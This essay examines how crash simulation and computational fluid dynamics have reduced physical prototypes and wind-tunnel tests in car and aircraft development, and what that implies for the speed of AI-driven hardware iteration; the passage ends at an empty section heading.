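# How simulation has replaced physical prototypes in cars and aircraft, and what that implies for AI-driven hardware development

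## What prototypes are for and where development time goes

A prototype is a physical version of a product that a manufacturer builds before regular production to find out whether the design works. Carmakers and aircraft makers used to learn most of what they knew about a new design from prototypes. They drove cars into walls, put scale models in wind tunnels and bent wings until they broke. Since the 1980s they have replaced much of this testing with computer simulation. Aeronautical engineers did this first, and carmakers adopted many of their methods, according to the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation*. How much time simulation can save depends on why the makers needed prototypes and how much of the development time the prototypes took up.

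The answer also bears on forecasts of an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots at an accelerating rate. This growth keeps accelerating only if each generation of machines is better or cheaper to make than the last, and humans or AIs have to find those improvements by designing, building and testing hardware. The speed of hardware iteration therefore helps determine the speed of the whole process. Even Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that takes very fast growth seriously, acknowledges that some technologies may have to wait for the physical infrastructure needed to run experiments.

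### One prototype cycle

A prototype cycle has four steps: design, build, test and correct. For a car's body, the steel shell that carries everything else, the cycle starts after planners have settled the size, price and styling and set targets for weight and crash performance. Body engineers design the panels, pillars and rails. A workshop or supplier makes the parts, usually with cheap "soft" tools that are good for a small batch, and mechanics build them into a car. Test engineers drive it over rough roads and run it into a barrier. If a front rail folds in the wrong place and pushes the pedals into the footwell, the body engineers correct the design by thickening the rail or moving a weld, and then need another car to test the change.

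*Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) describes the same loop. Engineers set goals, generate alternative drawings, build prototypes, test them and select among them. They repeat these steps until they have used the test results to find the best design they can get, and each extra round adds work.

Testing is a small part of the cycle, and most of the waiting is for parts. A crash takes a fraction of a second. According to WardsAuto, the carmaker sends specifications to suppliers, who build and deliver the parts. The carmaker then assembles a prototype, tests it, and returns some of the parts to the suppliers for more work.

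### Four reasons to build one

Engineers build prototypes to learn how a design behaves. Crash sensors, for example, have to sit where they will detect an impact, and when this work was still mostly physical, engineers found the right place by trial and error. The US National Research Council's *Research Directions in Computational Mechanics* (1991) noted that the process was slow when the feedback came from prototype tests, and that each new idea took a long time to confirm.

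Carmakers also build prototypes to check that parts fit. Different departments and dozens of suppliers design the pieces of a car, so a bracket that is fine on its own drawing may occupy the same space as another team's hose. Checking for such conflicts involves geometry but no difficult physics.

Carmakers have to prove the production process separately. A steel die has to produce thousands of body panels in the right shape, and workers have to be able to fit them to the car. A hand-built prototype tests little of this, so carmakers follow it with pilot runs on production equipment. Problems that remain after the pilot runs show up after launch. Clark and his colleagues studied production start-up at twelve companies and found that the Japanese projects took 1.4 months on average to return to normal quality levels, compared with 11 months for the American projects and 12 for the European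 ones.

Finally, a maker may need a physical vehicle to satisfy an authority. The authority's finding that a design meets the safety rules is called type approval for cars and certification for aircraft. The rules differ between countries and in some matters between US states, according to *Putting New Vehicles to the Test* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), so one design may face several sets of tests. Safety ratings also still require crash tests of real cars.

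Simulation can replace a prototype for one purpose but not for another. When General Motors revived its Bolt electric car, the engineers skipped nearly all the physical crash tests and ran real cars into barriers only for the final regulatory sign-off, according to Wheelfront's summary of an interview the car's chief engineer gave to another outlet. If that account is right, the engineers learned nearly everything about crashes from simulation but still needed physical tests for regulatory approval. It is probably more common for a prototype to stay in the schedule because several departments share it. A simulation may answer the crash engineers' question while the people checking assembly still need the car.

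### The computer methods

Computer-aided engineering (CAE) uses computer models to predict how a design will behave before anyone builds it. Most CAE relies on two kinds of model. A finite element model divides a structure into many small pieces and computes the forces on each piece and how it deforms. To make one for a car, an engineer starts from the computer drawings and covers every part with a mesh of small polygons. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates numerically how air or liquid flows around or through an object, and carmakers use it to reduce wind resistance.

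Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, while validation means checking a model's predictions against measurements of the real thing. A program can solve its equations correctly and still make wrong predictions, for example because an engineer entered the wrong strength for the steel. Validation also requires physical tests. Crash modellers adjust their models to the results of real crashes, so a company has to break a fair number of real cars, or at least real parts, before it can trust a model enough to stop breaking them.

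### Car development in the 1980s

The best baseline is the study by Clark and colleagues. They used questionnaires, interviews and internal documents to collect data on 29 projects at 20 companies, covering cars that reached the market between 1980 and 1987. They measured lead time from the start of work on the product concept to market introduction.

| Region | Projects | Average lead time (months) | Shortest and longest (months) | Average engineering hours |
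|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12 | 42.6 | 35.0 to 51.0 | 1.2 million |
| United States | 6 | 61.9 | 50.2 to 77.0 | 3.5 million |
| Europe | 11 | 62.6 | 46.0 to 97.0 | 3.6 million |
| All | 29 | 54.2 | 35.0 to 97.0 | 2.6 million |

A new car took about four and a half years to develop, though the time varied widely between projects. The companies chose which project to submit and tended to pick one they thought had gone well, so the typical project was probably slower.

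This baseline predates routine crash simulation, although the interviews indicated that engineers at all the companies already used computer-aided design and CAE heavily. Crashes are among the hardest things to compute, and as late as 1991 the National Research Council put a single run at 20 to 80 hours of supercomputer time. Preparing the separate model that such a run required often took another three to six person-months.

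The figures for prototypes are much less precise. Robert Ryan, president of a company that sold virtual prototyping software, told WardsAuto that BMW had needed five and a half years and 130 full-scale prototypes, at $350,000 each, to bring a 3 Series to market, which comes to $45.5 million in prototypes. An engineer interviewed by ASME remembered about 40 prototypes per car in the past and 10 to 15 more recently, at about $250,000 each. The National Research Council put the cost of a prototype crash test at $300,000 to $700,000, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Making jet engines fail, life jackets float, and cars crash by computer* put it at $50,000 to $750,000. These are scattered estimates rather than a survey of the 1980s. A few hundred thousand dollars per prototype seems safe, but the number of prototypes per car could easily be off by a factor of three.

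The number of rounds is the least certain figure. Ryan said that a single well-simulated prototype could replace "six successive prototypes". If that number and his 130 cars describe the same programme, which they may not, each round would have had roughly twenty cars. A carmaker builds and tests the cars in a round side by side, so dropping five from a round of twenty saves well over a million dollars but possibly no time, whereas dropping a whole round saves months.

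### An expression for programme time

A simple way to keep these things apart is to write

programme time = (number of prototype cycles × time per cycle) + tests of fixed duration

The last term covers tests that faster design work cannot shorten. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *From Idea to Product*, a trade association handout, mentions prototypes that may each cover up to a million miles over a year or two, trips to the Arctic Circle and Death Valley, and engines that run non-stop at maximum speed for the equivalent of 100,000 miles.

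Suppose a programme has four cycles of six months each and six months of fixed tests, for a total of 30 months. Removing one cycle cuts the total to 24 months, while keeping all four but shortening each to four months cuts it to 22. Doing both cuts it to 18. If a new tool instead made every cycle ten times faster, the cycles would take 2.4 months rather than 24, but the fixed tests would still take six. The programme would then take 8.4 months, making it about 3.6 times faster overall. Even instantaneous cycles would make it only five times faster. A tool's claimed design speedup therefore applies only to the cycles, and estimating its effect on the whole programme also requires knowing how long the fixed tests take.

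The expression leaves out the planning that comes before the first drawings. In *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development*, Clark and Fujimoto (1989) found that the novelty and scope of the product affect planning time, while changes in the production process and the skill of the organisation affect engineering time.

It also treats all the work as sequential, but in real projects some of it runs in parallel. *Project Scope and Project Performance* (Clark, 1989) describes a project as a network of activities, such as design, engineering of individual parts, prototype build and testing. The lead time is the length of the longest chain through the network, called the critical path. In Clark's example, replacing one new part with an old one shortens the project dramatically, but replacing another has no effect because the engineering of that part was not on the critical path. The sum should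 therefore include only cycles and tests on the critical path.

Overlapping steps shortens the path further. The dies for a car's outer panels were on that path, and Clark and colleagues found that Japanese companies began designing them before the first prototype was finished and began cutting them before the last prototype was finished, while American and European companies started later. Starting a die early is risky because the design may change, but the Japanese engineers kept sending preliminary drawings to the die makers, and late engineering changes made up 10 to 20 per cent of die costs in Japan, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in the United States.

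Clark and Fujimoto estimated the real Japanese advantage in lead time at about 12 months. Since all the carmakers had CAE, most of that difference must have come from something else. Western companies later narrowed the gap, and *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* (Ellison, Clark and colleagues, 1995) traced the improvement to suppliers, overlapping phases and project management. A before-and-after comparison of lead times across these years will therefore considerably overstate how much time simulation saved.

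### Fewer cycles, shorter cycles, or neither

Simulation can eliminate a round of prototypes. According to Dassault Systèmes (2020), BMW skipped the usual prototypes from soft tools for the 6 Series Gran Coupé and went straight from the simulated design to hardened production tools. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and it covers only crash safety. BMW still ran physical crash tests on early cars made with the production tools, and the results closely matched the predictions. If they hadn't, BMW would have had to rework hardened steel, so skipping this round makes sense only for a company that already has good reason to trust its models.

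Simulation can also shorten each cycle without reducing the number of cycles. In 1991 a simulated crash cost about $100,000, well below the price of a real one, but the larger gain was probably in time. Building the model took months, but an engineer could then change the thickness of a rail and get a new result within days, without waiting for a supplier. Some Japanese carmakers cut their engineering lead time from about 30 months to around 20 in the mid-1990s. Fujimoto (1997), in *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving*, attributed much of this to front-loading, which means finding problems earlier. Simulation helps with front-loading, though a company can do some of it without simulation.

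MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* reports no significant overall fall in the number of physical prototypes per project across 72 car projects between 1980 and 1999, when crash simulation spread through the industry. Western companies had more detailed crash models than Japanese companies but built at least as many prototypes. One reason is that when engineers have to translate or rebuild a model for each program, the results come too late, so the project goes ahead without them and the problems appear in prototype testing, as Machine Design's *Driving Concept Cars to Showrooms in 24 Months* describes.

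Managers described the other mechanism in interviews. Senior managers paid for more simulation and expected savings on prototypes. Their engineers, who had spent years or decades learning from physical cars, did not believe the results and built extra prototypes to check them, so the company paid for both. The prototype count may also have stayed flat because crash rules grew stricter over the period, in which case companies might have needed even more prototypes without the software, or because the savings arrived only with projects that began too late for the sample. The engineers were also right to doubt some of the virtual tests, which were poor substitutes for physical ones. For crashworthiness, though, the article attributes the waste to managers who could not persuade people to change how they worked.

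## Simulating a car crash

A carmaker that wants to skip a prototype has to trust how its crash model represents steel, welds, airbags and people. Nearly all crash models are finite element models. The programs that run them use an "explicit" method, which calculates the state of the whole car at each of a very large number of very short time steps.

### Building the model

Most of a car body is sheet steel a millimetre or two thick, so its mesh consists mainly of shell elements, which are flat, four-sided patches often about 5 mm across. The engineer enters the thickness of the sheet as a number. The corners of the patches are called nodes. The program tracks the position and speed of every node and uses them to calculate how far each patch has stretched or bent. *Crash FE Simulation in the Design Process* describes models with millions of nodes and hundreds of parts, from the main panels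 to small hinges.

Each patch needs a material law, a rule for calculating force from stretching. Under a small load, steel springs back to its original shape. Past a certain load it deforms permanently, which absorbs most of the energy of a crash. Steel also gets stronger as it deforms, and stronger still if it deforms quickly, so the engineer needs test data for several speeds. Stamping a flat sheet into the shape of a rail also thins the steel in some places and hardens it in others. For parts where this matters, BMW simulates the stamping first and transfers the result to the crash model, according to Dassault Systèmes' *Moving Towards Zero-Prototyping for Automotive Passive Safety*.

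The program must also handle contact between surfaces. In a crash, the rails fold up against themselves and the engine hits the firewall, the panel between the engine and the passengers. The rules for the separate patches don't prevent one sheet from passing through another, so at every step the program checks whether a node has crossed a nearby surface. If one has, the program pushes it back with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap. The simulated BMW frontal crash described in HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) had 120,000 elements and 117,500 contact segments, the pieces of surface that the program checks for collisions.

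Several thousand spot welds hold a typical steel body together. In the model, each weld is a small beam or block between two sheets, and the program deletes it when the load gets too high. A common rule is that the weld fails when

(N / N_max)^a + (S / S_max)^b ≥ 1

where N is the force pulling the sheets apart, S is the force sliding them past each other, and N_max and S_max are the strengths that engineers measure on welded samples. If both exponents are 2, a weld at 70 per cent of each limit just holds (0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98), while one at 75 per cent of each fails. Bolts and glue need rules of their own.

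A crash simulation also includes models of the airbags and dummies. The simplest airbag model assumes uniform pressure throughout the bag, which is reasonable once the bag is full but poor while it is unfolding. Markus Biewendt, head of vehicle safety at Volkswagen, told Automotive Testing Technology International in 2021 that his engineers were making progress on modelling the gas, which leaves the inflator at around Mach 8. The simulated dummy is a finite element copy of a physical crash dummy, so the simulation predicts what the physical dummy's sensors would read. It doesn't establish how well those readings predict human injuries. Volkswagen has also been developing models of the human body, including one with virtual muscles that react to braking.

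A crash simulation takes a lot of work before the first run. Roth and colleagues describe tools, made for a French carmaker, that let engineers define a new body in four weeks, compared with the months that were usual in 1991. The tools save time by simplifying the shapes, but engineers cannot refine those shapes into detailed ones once the design matures.

### A hundred thousand steps

At each step the program adds up the forces F on a node, divides by the node's mass m to get its acceleration, and moves the node:

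a = F / m

v_new = v_old + a × Δt

x_new = x_old + v_new × Δt

Here v is the node's speed, x its position and Δt the length of the step. The program uses the new positions to calculate how far each patch has stretched, then uses the material laws to calculate the new forces from that stretching, and begins the next step. Because it never has to solve one huge set of equations for the whole car, each step takes little computation, and the program can easily handle sudden events such as a fold closing or a weld breaking.

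The drawback is that the steps have to be tiny. Within one step a node can affect only its immediate neighbours. In real steel, a push travels as a stress wave at the speed

c = √(E / ρ)

where E is the stiffness of the steel (about 210 billion pascals) and ρ its density (about 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre). This comes to about 5,200 metres per second, or roughly 5,000. If the step is so long that a real wave would run right across an element and beyond, the calculation cannot keep up, and the errors grow from step to step until the results are meaningless. The step therefore has to satisfy

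Δt ≤ L / c

where L is the size of the element. For a 5 mm element the limit is 0.005 / 5,000 seconds, which is one microsecond. A crash lasts about 100 milliseconds, so the program needs about 100,000 steps. The BMW run in 2000 covered 70 milliseconds in about 58,000 steps, or 1.2 microseconds per step, which by the same formula corresponds to an element of about 6 mm.

The smallest element sets the time step for the entire car, so a single 1 mm element would make the whole run take five times as long. Engineers can avoid this by making a few small elements artificially heavy, since waves travel more slowly through denser material. Four times the density allows a step twice as long. If they do this to too many elements, though, the simulated car gains weight and crashes differently.

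Refining the mesh greatly increases computing time for the same reason. Halving the element size replaces each element with four, because a shell mesh covers a surface. It also halves the time step, so the run needs twice as many steps and takes 4 × 2 = 8 times as long. A run that took 30 hours with 5 mm elements would take ten days with 2.5 mm elements on the same computer. With 10 mm elements it would take less than four hours, but the mesh would be too coarse to follow the tight folds in a crumpling rail well.

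Adding processors speeds up a crash simulation, but less than proportionally. Each processor can handle a piece of the car, but the time steps have to be computed in order, and processors handling neighbouring pieces have to exchange results at every step. When BMW went from 32 processors to 64, computing speed rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 3.2 to 5.4 billion operations per second.

### From springs to whole cars

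In the 1970s engineers modelled a crashing car as a few heavy blocks, such as the engine and the passenger compartment, connected by springs. Each spring represented a part that crumples, and engineers had to crush a real part in the laboratory to find out how stiff the spring should be. These models were therefore of little use for parts that existed only as drawings. Engineers can simulate such parts with finite element models, which they build from only the shapes of the parts and the properties of the materials.

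Crash simulation software came from military and nuclear research. John Hallquist wrote DYNA3D at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 1976 to study the impact of nuclear bombs dropped at low altitude, and according to the Computer History Museum it became the foundation for commercial crash programs. At a 1978 engineering meeting in Stuttgart, the software company ESI Group presented a simulation of a fighter plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, and the German carmakers became interested. They first simulated single parts, then quarters and halves of a car body. All seven companies then tested two commercial programs in a joint project.

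The first full-car run at Volkswagen simulated a Polo hitting a rigid barrier at 50 km/h. The model had 5,555 shells, 106 beams and 5,100 nodes. ESI Group's own history gives both 1985 and 1986 as the date of the run. The run was important because it finished overnight, so an engineer could change the structure during the day and see the result the next morning.

The models then grew, and run times did not fall. Scharnhorst (1988), in *FEM CRASH*, reported models of about 10,000 elements and 40,000 time steps, which again took one night on a supercomputer. According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), a complex crash now takes around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors. Roth and colleagues explain that whenever computers get faster, engineers add parts, refine the mesh and improve the contact calculations, so a typical run takes as long as before. Mobility Engineering's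 *The Next Wave of Crash Simulation* predicts that models will grow from tens to hundreds of millions of elements.

Over forty years, much faster computers have hardly shortened the wait for one detailed crash result, because carmakers have chosen to use the added power for more accurate results and for running many simulations at once. A company could run a 1990s model in minutes today, but engineers need the greater accuracy to do without a prototype. A forecast that ten times more computing power will make each simulated test ten times faster therefore assumes that engineers will depart from their practice since the 1980s and use all the added power for speed.

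By the late 1990s, simulation was a regular part of car development. In *The crash in the machine*, Thomke, Holzner and Gholami (1999) wrote in *Scientific American* that carmakers increasingly relied on it to develop safer cars more quickly. BMW was one of them. It wanted its teams to work in parallel and test virtual cars while the design was still changing, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review, it first had to reorganise how its groups worked together.

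The same article found that the timing of the first simulation may matter more than its quality. Some Japanese carmakers ran their first crash simulations only months after starting on the vehicle's layout, using models that were probably far from perfect. Their Western competitors had better models but ran their first simulations months later. Engineers can still move a rail in response to a rough early result, but they may be unable to fix a problem that an accurate simulation reveals later.

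BMW Group says its team ran around 90,000 simulations for the latest 7 Series. These represent far fewer than 90,000 rounds of design and testing. At 30 hours per run, an engineer who waits for each result before making the next change can complete at most about 290 runs a year. The rest have to run in parallel, as different crashes of the same design or as variants of it. If each version of the car went through 50 different crashes, for example, 90,000 runs would cover 1,800 versions, and many of those would be alternatives that engineers tried at the same time.

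### The 6 Series Gran Coupé

Dassault Systèmes, which sold BMW the software, gives no figure for how closely the Gran Coupé's physical crash tests matched the predictions. It gives more detail on what BMW had to fix in its models before it could skip the soft-tool prototypes.

The earlier models simulated bending correctly but left out fracture. When the engineers allowed the sheet metal and spot welds to fail in the simulation, the front of the car was weaker than they had thought. In an offset frontal crash, where only part of the car's front hits the barrier, the old model was 30 per cent too stiff, judged by how far the firewall moved into the passenger compartment. This figure comes from comparing two simulations, so it does not measure how close either was to a real car. It does show that leaving out fracture made the car look safer than it was, and BMW now includes fracture as standard.

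To check the new material model, engineers pushed a hydraulic ram into a B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, until it broke. The simulation matched two such tests well in where the crack started and how it spread. But the ram moved at 2 mm per second, and a car crashing at 50 km/h moves about 7,000 times faster, so the tests were a good check on the cracking but not on how the steel behaves at crash speeds.

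BMW had spent years preparing for this by adopting the new crash software in stages. According to Engineer Live, its engineers had to successfully simulate a bare body hitting a rigid barrier before they could move on to a body with its trim and finally to a complete 5 Series. By early 2006 BMW had made more than 1,500 runs with the software. Magna Steyr, an Austrian company that develops and builds cars for other brands, did something similar for side impacts. In *A Novel Virtual Development Process for Side Impact at Magna Steyr*, Eichberger, Michbronn and colleagues describe a process that relies on simulations and checks them with tests on components. Both companies still did destructive tests, but on pillars and other parts, which are much cheaper and quicker to make than cars.

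The saving also carries a risk. SIMULIA's *Predictive Crashworthiness Simulation in a Virtual Design Process without Hardware Testing*, from the Dassault brand that makes the software, explains that BMW's engineers now get their first feedback from physical tests only after the production tools exist. The model of the new car therefore has to be right without early crash results to adjust it. Relying on the model this way is reasonable for a steel body much like the last one, but riskier for a car with new materials or new kinds of joint.

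### More crashes to pass

In 2021, Biewendt said that simulation had saved Volkswagen some prototypes over the years, but that the number of load cases had grown too. A load case is one particular crash, with a certain speed, angle, barrier and set of dummies. Regulators and rating organisations keep adding them, and each new variant of a car may have to go through the list again. In his account, better simulation let Volkswagen handle more complex scenarios with the same amount of testing.

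Suppose a carmaker needs four physical tests for each of ten load cases, 40 in all. Simulation cuts this to two per load case, but the number of load cases grows to 20, so the carmaker still needs 40 tests. Those tests now cover twice as many load cases, and the car is probably safer, but a count of prototypes would not show the improvement. Growth in load cases may partly explain the flat prototype counts that MIT Sloan Management Review reported.

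The number of simulations has grown as well. BMW Group (2026) reports running "thousands" per week and has an archive of more than a petabyte of results, which it now wants to use to train AI models. The company does not say how many physical tests these simulations replaced. That number would be hard to estimate, because nobody would have built a car to run most of them as physical tests.

In hardware development generally, a better tool may therefore lead to a better product instead of a faster programme, depending largely on whether the requirements stay the same. Customers and regulators demanded safer cars, so much of the gain from simulation went into safety. A company that builds robots for its own factories would not have to pass a longer list of crash tests every few years, so it could probably use more of the gain to shorten development.

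Volkswagen said it aimed to eliminate all hardware testing during development, including tests of individual airbags, and to keep only the release tests before a car goes on sale. Authorities have also begun to accept simulations for some approval tests. However, NAFEMS (2024), an association for engineering simulation, concluded in its history of the field that all major carmakers remain committed to combining simulation with physical tests.

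### What the models still get wrong

When asked which parts of crash testing are hardest to do virtually, Biewendt said that forecasting every possible issue was still demanding. But a few weaknesses of simulation are well known, and each shows up differently in a physical test.

Fracture is difficult to simulate because it starts in a very small area. Before a steel sheet tears, the stretching concentrates in a band about as wide as the sheet is thick, one or two millimetres. A 5 mm element averages over this band, so it shows much less stretching than the steel at the centre undergoes. Engineers compensate by setting the program to delete the element at a lower average value, which they choose to match tests. This value depends on the element size as well as the steel, so they have to choose it again when they refine the mesh. The steel's limit also depends on the direction of loading,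 and a sheet may withstand more deformation when sheared than when pulled. If the model fails to predict a tear, a rail or pillar that folds neatly in the simulation tears in the physical car. The torn part absorbs less energy, and the passenger compartment deforms more than predicted.

Joints cause similar trouble. Welding heats the surrounding steel and can soften it, especially in very strong steels, so a weld's strength depends on the sheets it connects. The engineers in Mobility Engineering's article say that the exact location of the welds and their capacity in different materials need specific attention. An error in modelling one weld can spread, because when a weld breaks, its neighbours have to carry its load and may break too. In the test, the seam then fails weld by weld, and a rail made of two welded halves opens up and bends sideways instead of crumpling along its length. The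 sensors record a drop in force at a moment when the simulated rail is still absorbing energy.

Batteries are a newer problem for crash simulation. Simulating the structure around them is fairly routine, and The Christian Science Monitor described in 1994 how US Electricar, a small manufacturer, used DYNA3D to crash-test its battery tray. The inside of a cell is much harder to simulate because it contains many layers of thin foil with an even thinner separator between them, and a small tear in the separator can cause a short circuit. A full-car model cannot represent each layer, so it treats the cell as a uniform block. Engineers therefore usually design the car so that nothing presses on the pack, and the model can predict whether the structure will keep it clear. If the design fails, a crash test shows a falling voltage, a rising temperature or a fire. The fire may start hours after the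 crash, but the simulation covers only the first tenth of a second.

Two nominally identical cars do not crash identically. Their sheets differ slightly in thickness and strength, some welds are better than others, and the dummy never sits in exactly the same place twice. These differences usually matter little, but when a rail is on the verge of folding either left or right, a tiny difference can change the crash considerably. Biewendt called crash behaviour "possibly chaotic" and said that one of the most important tasks was to understand the spread in results and make the design robust against it. Engineers do this by simulating the same crash many times with small random changes. If the results fall into two groups, they may add a dent that makes the rail fold the same way every time. HPCwire reported that in 2000 BMW had 40 servers for such runs alone, in addition to the 12 larger ones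 for its main crash simulations.

Scatter also makes it harder to judge a model. Suppose repeated tests of the same car vary with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and one test differs from the prediction by 5 per cent. That one crash is not enough to tell whether the model is wrong or the test car was slightly unusual. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of tests, so reducing it to 2 per cent would take (5/2)², or about six, identical cars. Because each prototype costs a few hundred thousand dollars, carmakers rarely crash that many to check one number.

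## Simulating airflow and reducing wind-tunnel tests

Crash modellers can get useful answers with a mesh no finer than about 5 mm. But the flow around an airliner contains eddies of every size from several metres down to about a hundredth of a millimetre, and even the small ones affect lift and drag. No computer can simulate them all, so every practical program approximates some of them. Whether a simulation can replace a wind-tunnel test depends largely on how accurate that approximation is.

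### What a flow solver computes

A flow solver is a program that calculates the speed, pressure and temperature of the air around a shape. An engineer first closes small gaps in the drawings, removes details that don't affect the airflow and meshes the surface, much as for a crash model. The engineer then fills the surrounding space with cells, very thin near the surface and larger farther out.

The solver adds up the mass, momentum and energy that pass through the faces of each cell. In a steady flow, as much mass must leave a cell as enters it, and any change in momentum must match the pressure and friction acting on the cell. The solver starts from a guess, such as a uniform wind, and corrects the values in all the cells until the flows and forces nearly balance. It then adds up the pressure and friction over the skin to get the lift and drag.

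Preparing the mesh can take longer than the calculation. *A Perspective on the State of Aerospace Computational Fluid Dynamics Technology* (Mani and Dorgan, 2023) estimates that building the surface mesh of a full aircraft takes up to two weeks with a regular grid but a few hours with an irregular one.

### Eddies too small to compute

The Reynolds number compares the momentum of the air with its viscosity, or stickiness:

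Re = ρ × U × L / μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, U its speed, L the size of the object and μ the viscosity. For a wing 7 metres from front to back, flying at 250 metres per second in the thin air at cruising height, this gives 0.38 × 250 × 7 / 0.000014, or about 47 million. At such high values most of the flow close to the skin is turbulent, meaning it breaks up into eddies, which break up into smaller ones until viscosity stops them.

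By a textbook estimate, the largest eddies are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest. For this wing the ratio is more than 500,000, so the smallest eddies are about 0.012 mm across. A mesh that fine in all three directions would need around 10^17 cells. Turbulence fills only a thin layer around the aircraft and the wake behind it, so fewer cells would be needed in practice, but even a twentieth as many would not fit in the memory of any existing supercomputer.

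The usual way around this is to compute only the average flow. Write the air's speed in one direction as u = ū + u′, where ū is the average and u′ the fluctuation around it, and do the same for the speed v in another direction. The equations contain products of speeds, and the average of such a product is

average(u × v) = ū × v̄ + average(u′ × v′)

The solver can calculate the first term on the right, but the second depends on the eddies that the averaging removed. A turbulence model estimates the second term with a formula whose constants researchers fitted to experiments on simpler flows. Engineers call this method Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS), after the equations it averages.

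RANS gives one steady answer and costs little enough that companies can run it many times. The formulas work well as long as the air follows the surface. But at a steep enough angle, the air breaks away from the wing, which engineers call separation, and leaves a churning region behind. Much of the flow then depends on large eddies that RANS has averaged out, and the model may put the separation in the wrong place.

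Large-eddy simulation (LES) calculates the large eddies as they move and uses a formula only for the small ones. It suits separated flow better, but it needs far more cells and has to follow the flow through time. *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (Malik and Bushnell, 2012), a NASA study based on contributions from outside experts, cites an estimate that using LES to simulate unseparated flow over a plain wing at a Reynolds number of 10 million would take 10^11 grid points, 5 million time steps and nearly 10^20 arithmetic operations. The researchers who made the estimate expected this to be a grand challenge in 2045. An earlier forecast was that LES of a whole aircraft would be possible in the 1990s.

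Both dates look wrong now. The largest supercomputers have a peak speed of more than 10^18 operations per second, and at a tenth of that speed 10^20 operations take about 17 minutes. Malik and Bushnell thought the real work would be at least ten times greater, which would still take only a few hours. Engineers have also found compromises that need less computation. Hybrid RANS-LES averages the flow near the skin and resolves eddies farther out, while wall-modelled LES uses a formula for the layer next to the skin, where the eddies are smallest. Several groups now run these methods on whole aircraft shapes, so the main question is now whether the results are accurate.

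### Why a small model does not reproduce flight

Wind tunnels have a problem with the Reynolds number too. A model at 2.7 per cent scale has a Reynolds number far below that of the real aircraft. Engineers can't make up for this by blowing the air 37 times faster, because they also have to match the Mach number, the ratio of the air's speed to the speed of sound, or shock waves would form in the wrong places. Instead, they can pressurize the air to make it denser, or use very cold gas, which is both denser and less viscous.

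The 777 was the first Boeing aircraft tested at high Reynolds numbers during development, according to *Investigation of Transonic Reynolds Number Scaling on a Twin-Engine Transport* (Curtin, Bogue and colleagues, 2002). The tests covered Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million, and Boeing extrapolated the results to the 40 to 50 million reached in cruising flight. Nobody knew before the first flight whether the trends would continue above 16 million.

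Boeing and NASA later tested a 777 model in the National Transonic Facility, a tunnel that uses nitrogen at about −157°C, and found that the trends continued up to a Reynolds number of 40 million. Between 3 and 40 million, the change in lift was equivalent to tilting the whole aircraft by about half a degree, and the change in its tendency to pitch nose-down was equivalent to moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by about 0.75 degrees. Curtin and colleagues concluded that uncorrected data from low Reynolds numbers can mislead designers.

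The same test also checked CFD programs. One RANS program predicted the changes in lift and pitching between Reynolds numbers of 10 and 40 million quite well, though its absolute values were off. None of the programs matched the trend in drag. An engineer can still use such a program by measuring lift at 10 million in the tunnel and adding the calculated change. Malik and Bushnell report that companies commonly correct tunnel data this way, and also calculate corrections for the tunnel's walls and the strut that holds the model.

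Testing at flight values is slow. The nitrogen plant took three weeks to fill the empty tanks, and testing at high pressure and low temperature emptied them in one or two weeks. Before the 777 test, cooling coils had broken and spilled water into the tunnel, so the crew lost more time and nitrogen to frost on the model.

### How many wings Boeing tested

Simulation has greatly changed design work for cruise, where the air mostly follows the aircraft's surface. Testing even a slight change in a wing's twist in a tunnel requires a new wing, and Boeing needed nearly four months to build a model. An engineer using simulation can change the twist and rerun the case the same day.

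Optimisation programs calculate which changes to a shape would reduce drag. The "adjoint" method finds the effect of every shape variable at once by solving one additional set of equations, which takes about as much computing as two runs. Altering one variable at a time would take 101 runs for each round of improvement on a wing with 100 variables. One of Boeing's main wing-design tools was simpler than RANS. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016) explain in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry* that it treated most of the air as frictionless and calculated the thin layer near the skin separately, an approach that works surprisingly well at cruise.

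*Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a presentation by a Boeing chief engineer, charts the number of wings tested for six aircraft but gives only five counts: 77, 38, 18, 11 and 11. The first count most likely covers both the 757 and the 767, which Boeing developed side by side and which the chart groups as one generation of technology. The other four counts would then match the remaining aircraft in date order.

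| Aircraft | Wings tested (probable reading of Ball's chart) | Figure given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 757 and 767 | 77 | 50 to 60, for the 767 alone |
| 737-300 | 38 | |
| 777 | 18 | |
| 737 Next Generation | 11 | |
| 787 | 11 | no more than a dozen planned |

The figures in the last column come from Boeing's press releases and from Aviation Week's *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7*, which attributes the 50 to 60 wings to the 767. If the chart's 77 wings cover both the 757 and the 767, the figures agree, leaving roughly 20 wings for the 757. If the 767 alone had 77, the chart must include minor variants that the press releases left out. Neither source defines how different two wings must be to count separately. Based on the 50 to 60 figure, the number of wings fell by a factor of about five from the 767 to the 787. The factor of seven that the chart seems to show probably comes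 from comparing the 757 and 767 combined with the 787 alone.

The number of wings Boeing tested also stopped falling. It tested as many for the 787 as for the 737 Next Generation about a decade earlier, although the number of CFD runs on the same chart grew to 60 times its starting level. The older 737 design tightly constrained its new wing, while the 787's wing was entirely new, so Boeing may have used its better tools to solve a harder problem.

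Testing fewer wings does not necessarily mean fewer rounds of testing. Boeing (2003) tested four wings in the first high-speed round for the 7E7 (later the 787) and planned two more rounds of low-speed and high-speed tests. Malik and Bushnell say that two or three design cycles are typical, each with extensive tunnel work, and that manufacturers aim for one. If the 767 also had three rounds, Boeing cut the number of wings per round from about 20 to four. Testing fewer wings per round, like building fewer prototype cars side by side, saves much more money than time.

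### The tunnel work that remained

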